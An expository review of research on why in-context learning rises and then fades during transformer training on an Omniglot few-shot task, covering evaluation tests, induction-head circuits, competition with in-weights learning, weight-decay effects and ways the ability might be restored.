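# Whether In-Context Learning Can Be Restored After It Fades During Transformer Training

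## The few-shot task and what it means to restore an ability

In-context learning (ICL) is the ability of a trained neural network to answer from examples in its input, without any change to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. For example, a chatbot uses ICL when someone gives it three invented words with their meanings and then asks it to use one of them. In-weights learning (IWL), the more ordinary kind, means answering from associations that training has stored in the weights, regardless of the examples in the input. Large language models do both. In small versions of the transformer, the type of network behind those models, ICL can appear during training and later fade while the error on the training task keeps falling. Whether ICL can be restored is partly an empirical question and partly a question of what counts as restoring it, and both depend on the details of one small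 task.

A transformer turns each element of its input into an embedding, a list of numbers, and passes these embeddings through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the input, and usually an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms each position separately. The heads and MLPs add their outputs to a running total at each position, called the residual stream, which later layers take as input. The network converts the final total at the last position into a score for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest score.

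### The task

Chan, Santoro and colleagues built the task from Omniglot in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022). Omniglot is a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. Each drawing is an exemplar, the character it shows is its class, and each class has an integer label. The network receives eight exemplar-label pairs, called the context, followed by a ninth drawing, called the query. It must output the query's label.

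Earlier work on few-shot learning (learning a new category from a handful of examples) usually reshuffled the labels for every sequence, so the network had to use the context. Chan and colleagues instead kept each character's label fixed throughout training. They also made many of the sequences "bursty", imitating how a rare word in natural text tends to appear several times close together. In a bursty sequence, the query's class and a distractor class each appear three times in the context, so outputting the most common label does not work.

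Suppose the character X has the label 23 throughout training, and Y has 24. A bursty sequence could then be Y 24, P 7, X 23, Y 24, X 23, Q 310, Y 24, X 23, followed by X as the query. A network can answer correctly by finding X in the context and copying the label next to it, or by ignoring the context and using a stored association between X and 23. The training loss is the same either way. Memorizing whole sequences is impractical because there are far too many. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, put the number of possible sequences at about 1.87 × 10²⁷, while a run of 50 million steps with 32 sequences per step covers at most 1.6 billion. By contrast, the table of drawings and labels has only 32,000 entries.

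Which strategy a network learns depends on the data. Chan and colleagues found more ICL and less IWL as they raised the share of bursty sequences. The same happened when they increased the number of classes from 100 to 1,600 and then, by rotating and flipping the drawings, to 12,800. More variation among the drawings of a class also had this effect, which surprised them because it makes the task harder. The variation apparently hampers storage more than matching. Recurrent networks, an older design that they matched to the transformer in depth and parameter count, never rose above chance on ICL.

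Later experiments modify this recipe. In 2023, Singh and colleagues made every training sequence bursty and trained for up to a hundred times as many steps. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues kept 12,800 classes but shrank the context to two pairs, one of them from the query's class. They also shrank the model to a two-layer transformer with eight attention heads per layer and no MLPs.

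### One example through every test

Training accuracy cannot distinguish the strategies, so researchers use evaluators, which are sets of test sequences on which the strategies give different answers. The table uses the short two-pair format, and its last three columns give the score of an idealized network that applies a single strategy perfectly. CIWL, or context-constrained in-weights learning, is a hybrid strategy in which the network uses stored associations to choose among the labels in the context.

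| Test | Sequence | Scored as correct | Chance | ICL only | IWL only | CIWL only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | X 23, Y 24, X ? | 23 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ICL | X 0, Y 1, X ? | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| IWL | C 2, Y 24, X ? | 23 | 1/12,800 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| CIWL | C 23, Y 24, X ? | 23 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Flip | X 24, Y 23, X ? | 24 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the ICL test, the labels 0 and 1 replace the trained ones, so the stored fact about X doesn't help. Scoring uses only the network's outputs for 0 and 1, so chance is 1/2 and the network gets no credit for merely picking a label from the context. Chan and colleagues mostly ran this test on characters the network had never seen. The later studies relabel characters from training, so the network may have a stored answer, 23, that interferes.

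The IWL test removes both X and 23 from the context. The network must then choose among all trained labels, so chance is 1/1,600 in the original task and 1/12,800 in the small version. If all of training was bursty, the correct label was always somewhere in the context, so a context without it is unlike any in the training data. A low score may then reflect the unfamiliar context more than a lack of stored knowledge.

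Singh and colleagues therefore added another test in 2023, "IWL-copy-available", which became the CIWL evaluator in 2025. It puts 23 back into the context but next to the wrong character, C. Nothing in the input links X to 23, so a network that still answers 23 must have the link in its weights, though it may need to see the label to use it. Networks that do very badly on the IWL test can do very well on this one. With two pairs and scoring restricted to the two labels shown, chance is 1/2. In the eight-pair version, a network copying a random label from the context would be right one time in eight.

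The flip test swaps the trained labels so that the two strategies give different answers. An answer of 24 follows the context and an answer of 23 follows the weights, so a score of 1 means that ICL dominates and a score of 0 means that stored associations dominate. A score of 1/2 is ambiguous because it can result from either an even balance between two working strategies or guessing.

### A missing circuit and an outvoted one

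The table describes networks with one strategy each. Real networks mix them, and then a low ICL score has more than one reading.

A made-up calculation shows the problem. In the ICL test, suppose that the part of the network responsible for ICL adds 1 point to the score of the correct label, 0. The stored associations have nothing relevant to contribute, since neither 0 nor 1 belongs to X, but they will still tilt the two scores a little, one way or the other depending on the characters. Let that tilt be anywhere between −*r* and *r* points with equal probability. For *r* of at least 1, the network answers correctly with probability

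$$\frac{r+1}{2r} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2r}.$$

The score is perfect at *r* = 1, 0.75 at *r* = 2, and 0.55 at *r* = 10. The contribution from ICL is the same in all three cases, and the score falls because the other contribution grows larger than it. A network whose ICL circuit has disappeared scores 0.5, so on a graph of accuracy against training time it looks nearly identical to a network at *r* = 10.

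The flip test doesn't help with this because it measures which strategy determines the answer, not whether the other is still present. In that test, the stored associations push consistently toward 23, and once the push exceeds 1 point, the score drops to 0 even though the circuit is as strong as before.

Real networks show such gaps between having an ability and displaying it. Chan and colleagues trained some models on data in which class frequencies follow a Zipfian distribution, where a few classes are very common and most are rare, as with words. At a moderate skew, these models did well on ICL when the scoring compared only the two labels in the context, but noticeably worse when it allowed every label, because they less often output a label from the context. In 2023, Singh and colleagues found a similar gap over time. In a network trained on 12,800 classes, the flip score was already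 declining during a period of training when the ordinary ICL score was not. The flip score alone would have suggested the loss of an ability that the ICL test could still detect.

To tell the cases apart, researchers must examine the network's internals, for instance by switching off the competing strategy and testing again. This requires knowing which components make up the ICL circuit.

### The induction circuit

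*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) described attention heads that complete repeated patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in the input, these heads make B more likely after a new A. On random repeated text, an induction head is defined as one that attends to the element that came after the earlier A and raises that element's score. The evidence that these heads account for most ICL is causal for small attention-only transformers and largely correlational for big language models. The networks here are mostly small, so attributing their ICL to induction heads is fairly safe.

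An attention head works with three vectors, each computed from the residual stream. The position doing the looking has a query vector *q* (unrelated to the query drawing, except that the drawing's position has one too). Every position *j* that it can look at has a key *k_j* and a value *v_j*. Leaving out a scaling constant, the head gives position *j* the weight

$$a_j = \frac{e^{q\cdot k_j}}{\sum_m e^{q\cdot k_m}}$$

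and returns the weighted sum of the values. Attention is thus a soft lookup, in which the best-matching key gets the most weight but seldom all of it.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, broke the circuit into five steps on a version of the Omniglot task. For the sequence X 23, Y 24, X they go as follows:

1. At the position of 23, a head in the first layer attends to the position just before it, where X stands.
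2. The head copies information about X into the residual stream at 23's position, which now encodes both "this is 23" and "X came before". The same happens for 24 and Y.
3. At the final X, a head in the second layer takes its query vector from X itself, its keys from the information that the first layer copied, and its values from the labels.
4. The query vector matches the key at 23's position, since both encode X, and so most of the attention goes there.
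5. The head copies 23 to the output.

The circuit does not depend on X having had the label 23 in training. If the label next to X is 0, the circuit outputs 0. It does not require MLPs, but it does require two layers because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) points out, the label and the later query initially share no information, so the model must copy information about the first X to its label before the two can match.

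The five steps form three parts. The first-layer head links each label to its exemplar (steps 1 and 2), the second-layer head finds the match (step 4 and the query and key half of step 3), and the same head copies the label (step 5 and the value half of step 3). Muşat and colleagues reached the same division by studying how a simplified transformer's weights change during training. They proved that the weights move within only 19 dimensions and observed that only three of these end up mattering, one for each part.

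All three parts have to work. Singh and colleagues illustrated this in 2024 with a toy model in which a network learns three vectors **a**, **b** and **c**, and the loss depends only on their product:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j,k}\left(a_i^{*}b_j^{*}c_k^{*} - a_i b_j c_k\right)^2,$$

where the stars mark the correct values. If any one vector is zero, the product is zero and the other two achieve nothing. The gradient for **a** also contains **b** and **c** as factors, so while all three are small none of them improves quickly. The real networks behaved in much this way. They sat for a long time at 50 percent accuracy, guessing between the two labels in the context, and then jumped to 99.99 percent.

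To find out which parts caused the wait, the team used clamping, holding chosen parts of a network's computation fixed while the rest trains. The jump took about 200,000 training iterations with nothing clamped, and about 75,000 when the team supplied the first layer's work from the start. When they supplied the whole matching operation, there was no plateau, and the copying part improved smoothly from the beginning.

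A low ICL score could also mean that the circuit is broken in one place, with two of its three parts still working, rather than absent or outweighed by a competing one. A circuit broken this way would score exactly at chance, but it might be much easier to repair than to build.

In the same work, several second-layer heads learned the induction behavior. Deleting the strongest one lowered accuracy by only about 1 percentage point, although that head alone could reach 98 percent. A small drop in accuracy after deleting a head therefore does not show that the head was doing nothing.

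### Five findings that could pass for restoration

A claim that ICL "survived" or "was restored" could refer to any of five results. These results have different implications for a network whose ICL has already faded, and the later sections distinguish between them.

In a **prevention** experiment, the experimenters change something from the start of training, and the ICL score never falls. They might add L2 regularization (a penalty on the squared size of the weights) or change which drawings appear in the context. This is the most common kind of evidence. It provides some evidence about why ICL fades, but no network in such an experiment has lost ICL, so it doesn't show whether the same change would help a network that has.

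A component of the induction circuit can keep working as before even after the ICL score has fallen to chance. Singh and colleagues reported this in 2025 for the second layer of their networks. This doesn't show that the ability survives, because part of an induction circuit can't perform the few-shot task on its own. The component may also have lasted only because the strategy that replaced ICL uses it.

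**Return after a change of weights.** Here the experimenters take a network whose ICL has faded, alter some of its weights without further training, and find that ICL works again. One way is to put back weights from an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the network from when ICL was strong. Putting back all the weights is trivial, since it just reloads the old network. The result is more interesting when replacing a small or well-defined part of the weights is enough, because this locates what changed.

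Another way is to delete part of the trained weights, which gives stronger evidence. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, did this on a different task, linear regression. Each sequence contained inputs *x* with outputs *y* = *w*·*x*, and the network had to work out *w* from the context. When the training data used only a small set of vectors *w*, performance on new vectors first improved and then worsened as the network memorized the old ones. They then computed the trained network's Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the output is to a change of the weights in each direction. In the second layer's MLP, they kept only the part of the weights lying in the most sensitive directions. Performance on new vectors rose, closing about half the gap to the best point earlier in training, and performance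 on the memorized vectors fell. The same operation on that layer's attention weights only did harm.

The edit removes parts of the weights and involves no training, so whatever produces the recovered half was very probably already in the final network, outvoted by the memorized material. This is very direct evidence that an ability can be outvoted. It is unclear how far the result carries over to the Omniglot task, because regression is a different problem and the memorized material was in an MLP, which the two-layer networks of 2025 do not have.

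**Faster relearning.** The experimenters train the faded network further on data that reward ICL, and it regains the ability in fewer steps than a new network needs. The return of ICL alone is weak evidence of restoration, because data that only ICL can solve may teach it to a network that retains no trace of it. A head start could also come from other things the faded network has already learned, such as useful label embeddings and how to copy labels to the output. A fair test would therefore include a network that has learned these things but never had ICL. The clamping results make a head start plausible wherever parts of the circuit remain, and suggest that its size should depend on which parts remain.

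In a **spontaneous return**, the ICL score climbs again as training continues on the same data, without any intervention. In 2025 Singh and colleagues saw this in two-layer transformers with MLPs, trained on 12,800 classes with five drawings each instead of 20. They called the ICL there "transient and resurgent", and because of it they limited their main analysis to networks without MLPs, where claims about the end state seemed safer. In any such experiment, a score that falls and stays low may show only that ICL was absent when training stopped.

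## The 2023 experiments in which in-context learning rose and then faded

In 2023, Singh and colleagues showed that a network can learn ICL and then lose it while its training loss is still falling. Most earlier research had assumed that this would not happen. They took a network that earlier work had found to be good at ICL and trained it for much longer.

The default network had 12 layers, eight attention heads per layer, and an embedding width of 64. It trained on 1,600 Omniglot characters with 20 drawings each, in contexts of eight pairs. A small image-recognition network converted the drawings to embeddings and trained together with the transformer. Most runs lasted 50 million steps, although the team stopped some early once the fade was obvious. They ran each configuration from two random seeds, and the results were qualitatively similar, but two runs are too few to say much about small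 differences between settings.

In 2022, Chan and colleagues stopped training at 500,000 steps, before the ICL score peaked. They saw ICL decline in some runs, but those runs included sequences whose context lacked the query's class. The network cannot copy the label from such a context and can reduce the loss only by storing the label in its weights, so one would expect a drift towards IWL. Singh and colleagues used only bursty sequences, and ICL is enough to solve all of them.

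ICL faded anyway. Its score rose and then declined, while the IWL score rose slowly. Accuracy on the training data was 100 percent, and the training loss kept falling.

The loss can keep falling after the network stops making errors because training uses cross-entropy, which is −ln *p* when the network gives the correct label a probability of *p*. Raising *p* from 0.99 to 0.999 leaves the accuracy unchanged but cuts the loss from 0.010 to 0.001. The loss was therefore still falling while ICL disappeared, and a developer who watched only the loss would not have noticed.

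### What changes the peak and the decline

The team then varied the settings and compared how high the ICL score climbed and how fast it fell.

| Change | Peak of the ICL score | Decline |
|---|---|---|
| More layers | No clear trend; lower with 18 layers than with 12 | About the same |
| 10, then 15, then 20 drawings per class | Higher with more | Steeper with more |
| 160 drawings per class instead of 20 | Lower | Steeper |
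| 12,800 classes instead of 1,600 | Higher | Gentler |
| Zipf exponent 1 instead of 0 | Much later | Gentle |
| Zipf exponent 2 | No ICL | None to measure |
| Classes made from LLaMA tokens | Lower and earlier | Faster |
| Wider embeddings | Higher | Gentler |

The result for depth rules out the simplest remedy, a deeper network. Later work suggests that extra depth can even hurt. In *Learning to grok*, He, Doshi and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders). The transformers needed at least two layers to handle tasks absent from training, and deeper ones gained this ability but later lost it.

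In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) repeated the Omniglot experiment with four seeds per configuration and again saw ICL rise early and gradually decline. Their ordinary 12-layer network kept less ICL and showed more IWL than two alternatives of the same depth. One alternative passed its input through the same four layers three times, so it had only a third as many layer weights. Its result fits the idea that ICL lasts longer when a network has less room to store labels. The other alternative started with four layers and grew to 12 by duplicating layers during the first 100,000 steps, and it scored about the same as a plain 4-layer network. A lack of room is a less likely explanation here, because the duplicated layers then trained separately and the network had as many weights as the ordinary one. Its early training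 with fewer layers seems to have mattered.

Adding classes and adding drawings per class both enlarge the table that IWL has to store, but they affect ICL differently. Singh and colleagues compared two datasets of 256,000 drawings, one with 12,800 classes of 20 drawings each and one with 1,600 classes of 160. ICL peaked higher and declined more gradually with 12,800 classes. Each drawing comes up equally often in both datasets, so the cause must involve the classes. Over 50 million steps, each class supplies the query about 1 million times if there are 1,600 classes, and 125,000 times if there are 12,800. The team suggested that this lower frequency may explain the difference.

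A Zipfian skew makes most classes rarer without adding any. The class of rank *x* gets a share of the queries proportional to *x*^(−α), so an exponent α of 0 means all classes are equally common. With 1,600 classes and α = 1, the most common class gets 13 percent of the queries and the rarest about 1 in 12,700, which is almost what every class gets in a uniform set of 12,800. The effect on the decline of ICL was also similar to that of the larger uniform set. With α = 2, the ten most common classes account for 94 percent of the queries, so a model can nearly solve the task by memorizing a handful of labels, and ICL never appeared.

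To check whether the fade was specific to handwritten characters, the team replaced the drawings with token embeddings from LLaMA, a family of language models. A token is a word or a piece of one. They grouped similar tokens into 3,200 classes of five, one of which contained "Britain", "England", "Madrid", "Spanish" and "Espagne". They made eight datasets by clustering the tokens from each of four LLaMA models twice. ICL never emerged from one starting point, but it faded every time it did emerge.

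They attributed the low peak and quick decline to the smaller number of exemplar-label pairs, 16,000 instead of 32,000. Another possible reason is that the token embeddings were fixed in advance, while the embeddings of the drawings developed during training. The network was still doing the few-shot task rather than reading text, so the result is only weak evidence about whether ICL fades in language models.

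More classes, a moderate skew and wider embeddings all delayed the fade without removing it. The first two are also properties of natural language, and the team suggested this might be why nobody had reported the fade in large language models. Only an L2 penalty on the weights seemed to remove the fade, at least for as long as the runs lasted.

All of this evidence concerns preventing or delaying the loss of ICL. Singh and colleagues did not try to retrain a network after its ICL had faded. They advised measuring ICL throughout training and, if necessary, stopping before it fades.

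### Evidence that the strategies compete

Singh and colleagues proposed that ICL fades, even though it solves the task, because it competes with IWL for resources, perhaps for space in the residual stream. Two circuits that both need the same 64 numbers may interfere with each other. If that is right, widening the stream should reduce this interference, and wider networks did keep ICL for longer.

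To test whether width simply makes a network better at ICL, the team trained networks of different widths on data that allowed only one strategy. ICL-only training used sequences like those of the ICL test, and IWL-only training used sequences like those of the IWL test. Greater width consistently improved IWL but did not consistently improve ICL.

This makes the objection much weaker. If width only strengthened each strategy separately, it would mainly have strengthened IWL, and we would expect ICL to fade sooner in wide networks, but it faded later. It therefore seems to matter that both strategies share one network, and competition for space is a natural candidate for the reason.

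The evidence is still indirect because the team did not locate either circuit. Width also changes more than the size of the residual stream. With eight heads and a width of 64, each head compares vectors of eight numbers, and a wider network compares longer vectors unless it also has more heads. Longer vectors may let the network distinguish matching drawings from non-matching ones more sharply, which could prolong ICL even if the circuits do not compete for space. ICL-only accuracy would not necessarily show this, since a match can become sharper without changing which label scores highest.

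Which part of the network gets wider also matters. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that wider MLPs shifted the balance towards memorization. The two results are compatible if MLPs mainly provide storage, as earlier work on language models suggests. Wider MLPs could then store more associations without widening the residual stream that both strategies share.

### Why stored labels might win in the end

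Competition explains why one strategy might have to give way, but not why it should be ICL. Singh and colleagues conjectured that ICL is always slightly imprecise because attention is a soft lookup, and that cross-entropy loss keeps penalizing this imprecision after accuracy reaches 100 percent. They left the conjecture for later work to test.

A simplified head shows the size of the effect. Suppose that it attends only to the eight labels in the context, three of which belong to the query's class, and that the matching labels get an attention score *s* points higher than the other five. The share of attention that goes to the wrong labels is

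$$\frac{5}{5+3e^{s}}.$$

This is 0.18 for *s* = 2 and 0.011 for *s* = 5. It shrinks quickly but never reaches zero. Later layers can amplify the leading label, so the final loss can be smaller. But two drawings of the same character can look different, and in those cases *s* may be small.

Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, turned a similar idea into a theory. In their model, one predictor uses only the context, another uses only stored labels, and a gate learns to pick whichever has the lower expected error on a given input. They limited how sharply the context predictor can match, by a constant *B*. For eight pairs with three relevant ones, and ignoring a small smoothing term, its loss is at least the expression above with *s* = 2√*B*. The loss of the stored predictor has no such floor when labels are fixed. With *C* possible labels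 and *N* examples of the same input, it can come down to roughly

$$\frac{C-1}{2}\cdot\frac{\ln N}{N}.$$

For *B* = 1 and *C* = 10, the context predictor cannot get below 0.18, and the stored predictor falls below that level after about 120 examples. The gate should therefore select the context predictor at first and the stored predictor later, making in-context learning rise and then fade.

The theory shows that the conjecture is coherent, but not that soft attention causes the fade in real transformers. The floor comes from the limit the team placed on matching, and a trained network might keep sharpening its attention. Chan, Chen and colleagues acknowledged that they had not settled the case Singh and colleagues studied, in which both strategies can solve the task.

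The experiments also gave mixed results. On artificial data with a single context pair, always from the query's class, in-context learning did not fade even after millions of steps, so the fade is not universal. This result fits the conjecture rather well, since the context contains only one label and a head has no other label to confuse it with.

A result on Omniglot with very noisy images is harder to explain if ICL fades because stored labels eventually work better. A network trained to rely on stored labels never became more accurate than one trained with a relevant context every time, yet the ordinary network still lost ICL as its training set grew. The comparison is imperfect because the network trained with relevant contexts also had fixed labels and may have memorized some of them.

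### Stricter tests show the fade earlier

The 2023 results described so far come from the ordinary ICL and IWL tests. In an appendix, Singh and colleagues also ran two other tests on shorter training runs that used embeddings from a frozen, pretrained image network. One was the flip test, which swaps the trained labels, and the other later became the CIWL evaluator.

The flip score rose above 0.5 before its early decline with 12,800 classes, but with 1,600 classes it rose for a while and then declined without reaching 0.5. The networks trained on 1,600 classes could use new labels for familiar characters when the labels were 0 and 1, but they usually failed to follow a context that contradicted what they had stored. The peak on the ordinary test therefore overstates how much they relied on ICL.

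The other test hinted at what was replacing ICL. Its score was higher than the ordinary IWL score and began to rise earlier. Random copying can explain part of the gap, but pure IWL would not need the label to be present. The team concluded that copying from the context played some part, and in 2025 they identified ICL's replacement as the hybrid strategy, CIWL.

### The fade in other networks and tasks

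In 2025, Singh and colleagues reproduced the effect in their two-layer transformer, where ICL and CIWL coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences. The timing varied with the initial weights, but the choice and order of the training data made almost no difference. This network had no MLPs, where earlier work had located most stored facts, so the fade does not require them. The same paper includes new runs of the 12-layer design from 2023, in which ICL declined so slowly that it had not fully faded when training ended.

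Chan, Chen and colleagues also found that in a long Omniglot run with two-pair contexts that always included the query's class, ICL weakened after a few million steps but never vanished. In their main Omniglot experiments, 20 common characters made up 90 percent of the queries and 1,603 rare ones the rest. ICL appeared for the rare characters and then faded, but never appeared for the common ones. The network may have stored the common characters' labels before it had time to learn ICL, since a common character came up about as often in the first 200 steps as a rare one did in 100,000.

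Outside image classification, *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) describes the same pattern in networks that predict sequences of states from their transition probabilities. The networks first learn a solution that also works on new sequences, then gradually replace it with one that fits the training set better but takes longer to learn. The regression networks that Bernstein and colleagues partly repaired had lost ICL in much the same way.

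Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, reproduced the fade in an even simpler network, with one attention head followed by an MLP. Each context contained 30 points on a sphere, divided into five classes by a labeling rule, and the network had to classify another point. They trained networks on a fixed number of rules and tested ICL with new ones. With two rules, the network memorized them almost at once. With 4, 8 or 16 rules, ICL appeared and then faded, and with 512 or 2,048 it was more persistent. This matches the effect of the number of classes in the 2023 experiments, although this network memorizes whole rules instead of the labels of single characters.

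The network is small enough that the team could inspect its weights directly. At the peak of ICL, the weights resembled a solution the team had worked out by hand, in which the head attends to context points near the query and copies their labels. By the end of training, the weights had changed and no longer seemed to carry out that procedure. This evidence is not conclusive, because the MLP makes the final weights hard to interpret. But it suggests that in a network with only one head, the ICL mechanism itself changes as ICL fades, so removing the competing strategy afterwards might not restore ICL.

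## Weight penalties that prevent the fade and weight penalties that cause it

With L2 regularization, training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{data}}+\lambda\sum_i\theta_i^2,$$

where the first term is the usual loss, the θ_i are the weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each weight shrinks a little at every step unless the data push it back up.

Two papers report opposite effects of weight penalties on ICL, but the results are compatible because the penalties applied to different weights. In 2023, Singh and colleagues found that a penalty stopped ICL from fading. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, built a smaller network in which ICL fades only under a penalty. The smaller network is also simple enough for researchers to work out what should remain after ICL fades.

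### A penalty on the whole network

Singh and colleagues penalized all the weights of their 12-layer network, except some normalization parameters, from the start of training. ICL declined more gradually at higher λ, and at high enough values its score stayed flat for the rest of the run. At some settings, IWL rose and then fell instead of ICL. The total training loss, including the penalty, leveled off at a higher value than without the penalty, probably because a penalized network can't keep enlarging its weights to assign higher probabilities to its answers.

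This weight penalty was the most robust way the team found to preserve ICL, but the networks that kept ICL had little or no IWL. The team knew of no better way to get both than to stop training at the right time. The IWL test can't detect CIWL, the hybrid strategy that needs the correct label in the context, so the penalized networks may have stored more in their weights than the test showed. Even so, whatever they stored did not override ICL.

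The fade returned when λ exceeded about 0.0001. IWL accuracy never rose above zero in those runs, so pure IWL can't have replaced ICL. Singh and colleagues concluded that the network was over-regularized, which presumably means the penalty also shrank the weights that ICL needs.

Their optimizer, Adam, may have contributed. It divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's recent typical size. Once a network solves the task, the gradient from the data becomes tiny, and the penalty can account for most of each update even if λ is small. For the same reason, their values of λ are not directly comparable with those of Nguyen and Reddy, who used plain gradient descent.

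### Is ICL the solution with smaller weights?

Singh and colleagues inferred that ICL is the lower-norm solution, meaning that it solves the task with smaller weights overall. Suppose that a network could settle on pure ICL or pure IWL, with data losses *L* and sums of squared weights *S*. The total is lower for ICL if

$$\lambda\,(S_{\text{IWL}}-S_{\text{ICL}})>L_{\text{ICL}}-L_{\text{IWL}}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ICL reaches a loss of 0.010 with *S* = 1,000 and IWL reaches a loss of 0.001 with *S* = 4,000. Without a penalty, IWL is better by 0.009, but any λ above 0.000003 makes ICL better. A small penalty can be enough because the two strategies differ so little in loss once both answer correctly.

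ICL plausibly needs smaller weights than IWL, because one matching rule serves every class, while IWL has to store something for each of the 1,600. But the team inferred this difference from how the scores responded to the penalty, and a second experiment complicates it. In that experiment, they applied weight decay to only one type of layer at a time. Decay on either the MLPs or the network that converts drawings to embeddings reduced the fade. With decay on the attention layers alone, ICL still faded.

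The choice of layer made such a difference that the total size of the weights is probably not all that matters. A more careful inference is that ICL needs smaller weights specifically in the MLPs and the image network. This fits the earlier evidence that MLPs store facts. The image network could also store labels, since it trained together with the transformer and could have learned to encode information about a character's label in its embedding.

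The idea for the experiment came from grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and much later starts to handle new ones. Singh and colleagues described the fade of ICL as in a sense the opposite, because the network moves from a more general solution to a less general one. Weight decay often promotes grokking, so they expected it to counteract the fade, and it did.

Researchers disagree about the role of the weight norm in grokking. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) tracked 20 training runs, 14 of which had a real delay between memorizing and generalizing. In all 14, the norm was lower at generalization than at memorization. The norm at memorization did not predict the length of the delay, but networks whose norm fell faster generalized sooner. These results suggest that the falling norm plays a role, but a network trained with weight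 decay will often have smaller weights later in training, whatever causes it to generalize.

Networks have also grokked while their weights grew, so grokking does not require weights to shrink. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026), which defends a causal role for the norm, cites work by Golechha in which networks trained without weight decay grokked on images and film reviews while their norms rose. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports the same for modular arithmetic, where the final networks had larger weights than at the start of training. These results don't show whether a memorizing network with the same loss would have had still larger weights.

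*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes a closer parallel to the fade of ICL, called "anti-grokking". After about 10 million steps on the same data with no weight decay, networks that had learned to generalize lost the ability, just as ICL can fade without a penalty. The comparison with grokking therefore makes the L2 result less surprising, but it doesn't establish that total norm is the cause.

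### A network that loses ICL only under a penalty

Nguyen and Reddy simplified the few-shot task to analyze it mathematically. Before training, they drew *K* random vectors of 63 numbers, called items, and gave each a permanent label of +1 or −1. Every training sequence contained 100 labeled items, followed by an unlabeled copy of one of them as the target. The network could predict the target's label by finding the matching item in the context or by using the label stored in its weights. They tested ICL with new items and IWL with trained items that had no match in the context.

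Their network had one attention layer followed by an MLP. One attention layer is enough because each input element contains both an item and its label, so no earlier head has to link them. The network memorized the labels and never acquired ICL when *K* was well below 10,000. When *K* was well above 10,000, it acquired ICL abruptly after a long plateau and showed no IWL.

When the team kept training for much longer, ICL faded, provided that they penalized the attention head more heavily than the MLP. They also varied the penalty on the attention layer and recorded when ICL accuracy fell back to 90 percent after reaching 99 percent. The stronger the penalty, the sooner this happened. Under the weakest penalties, ICL did not fade before the run ended, and under the strongest, the network never acquired it. This pattern is much better evidence that the penalty causes the fade than a single comparison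 would be.

To explain the results, they reduced the network to a "minimal model". It adds two logits, numbers whose sum *z* gives the label +1 the probability σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). The MLP computes one logit from the target item alone, so it can contribute only stored knowledge. The attention head computes the other from the context:

$$z_{\text{ATT}}=w\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{e^{\beta\,x_j\cdot x}}{\sum_k e^{\beta\,x_k\cdot x}}\,\ell_j.$$

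Here *x* is the target, the *x_j* are the *N* context items, and the ℓ_j are their labels. Two trainable numbers, β and *w*, describe the whole head, and both must be large for ICL to work. β sets how sharply the head picks out the item that matches the target. If different items have nothing in common, the target's copy in the context receives a share e^β/(e^β + *N* − 1) of the attention. With 100 items, this is 1 percent at β = 0, 60 percent at β = 5 and 97 percent at β = 8. *w* sets how strongly the label the head finds affects the answer.

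The MLP and the head in this model compete because they learn from the same error. When the MLP already predicts the correct label, little error remains for the head to learn from, and vice versa. They have separate weights, so they can't compete for space. This differs from the competition for the residual stream that Singh and colleagues suspected in 2023.

The evidence for the additive split is fairly good. While ICL works, the model's loss on the ICL test is about e^(−*w*). On the IWL test, where no copy exists, the head picks an unrelated item and is wrong half the time, for an average loss of about *w*/2. The two losses should therefore obey

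$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IWL}}\approx-\tfrac12\ln\mathcal{L}_{\text{ICL}},$$

and a mirror-image relation should hold after the fade. Losses from the original one-layer network, which has no built-in split, followed these curves closely.

### How the penalty produces the fade

Once the network has acquired ICL, nearly all the attention goes to the copy, and the head contributes *w* to the correct label. Let φ be the MLP's logit for the correct label. The loss on one example is then −ln σ(φ + *w*). Its slope with respect to *w* is −σ(−φ − *w*), and σ(−φ − *w*) is simply the probability that the network still gives to the wrong label. Nguyen and Reddy added a penalty λ*w*²/2, so gradient descent changes *w* at the rate

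$$\frac{dw}{dt}\approx\big\langle\sigma(-\phi-w)\big\rangle-\lambda w,$$

where the angle brackets denote an average over the trained items. The remaining error pushes *w* up, and the penalty pulls it down.

Without a penalty, the second term is zero and *w* keeps growing, though more and more slowly, so ICL doesn't fade. A penalty makes *w* settle where the two terms balance. The table gives this point for λ = 0.01, assuming φ is the same for every item.

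| MLP's logit for the correct label (φ) | Value at which *w* settles | Probability still on the wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 | 3.4% |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.9% |
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.43% |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.005% |

At first the MLP has memorized no labels, so the model relies entirely on copying. But the penalty keeps *w* from rising above 3.4, which leaves an error of 3.4 percent for the MLP to learn from. As the MLP memorizes labels, φ rises, the error shrinks, and the penalty pulls *w* down. By φ = 10, *w* is close to zero. The process is slow because the MLP learns from a small error throughout. Nguyen and Reddy calculated that ICL disappears roughly when the average of e^(−φ) has fallen to the size of λ.

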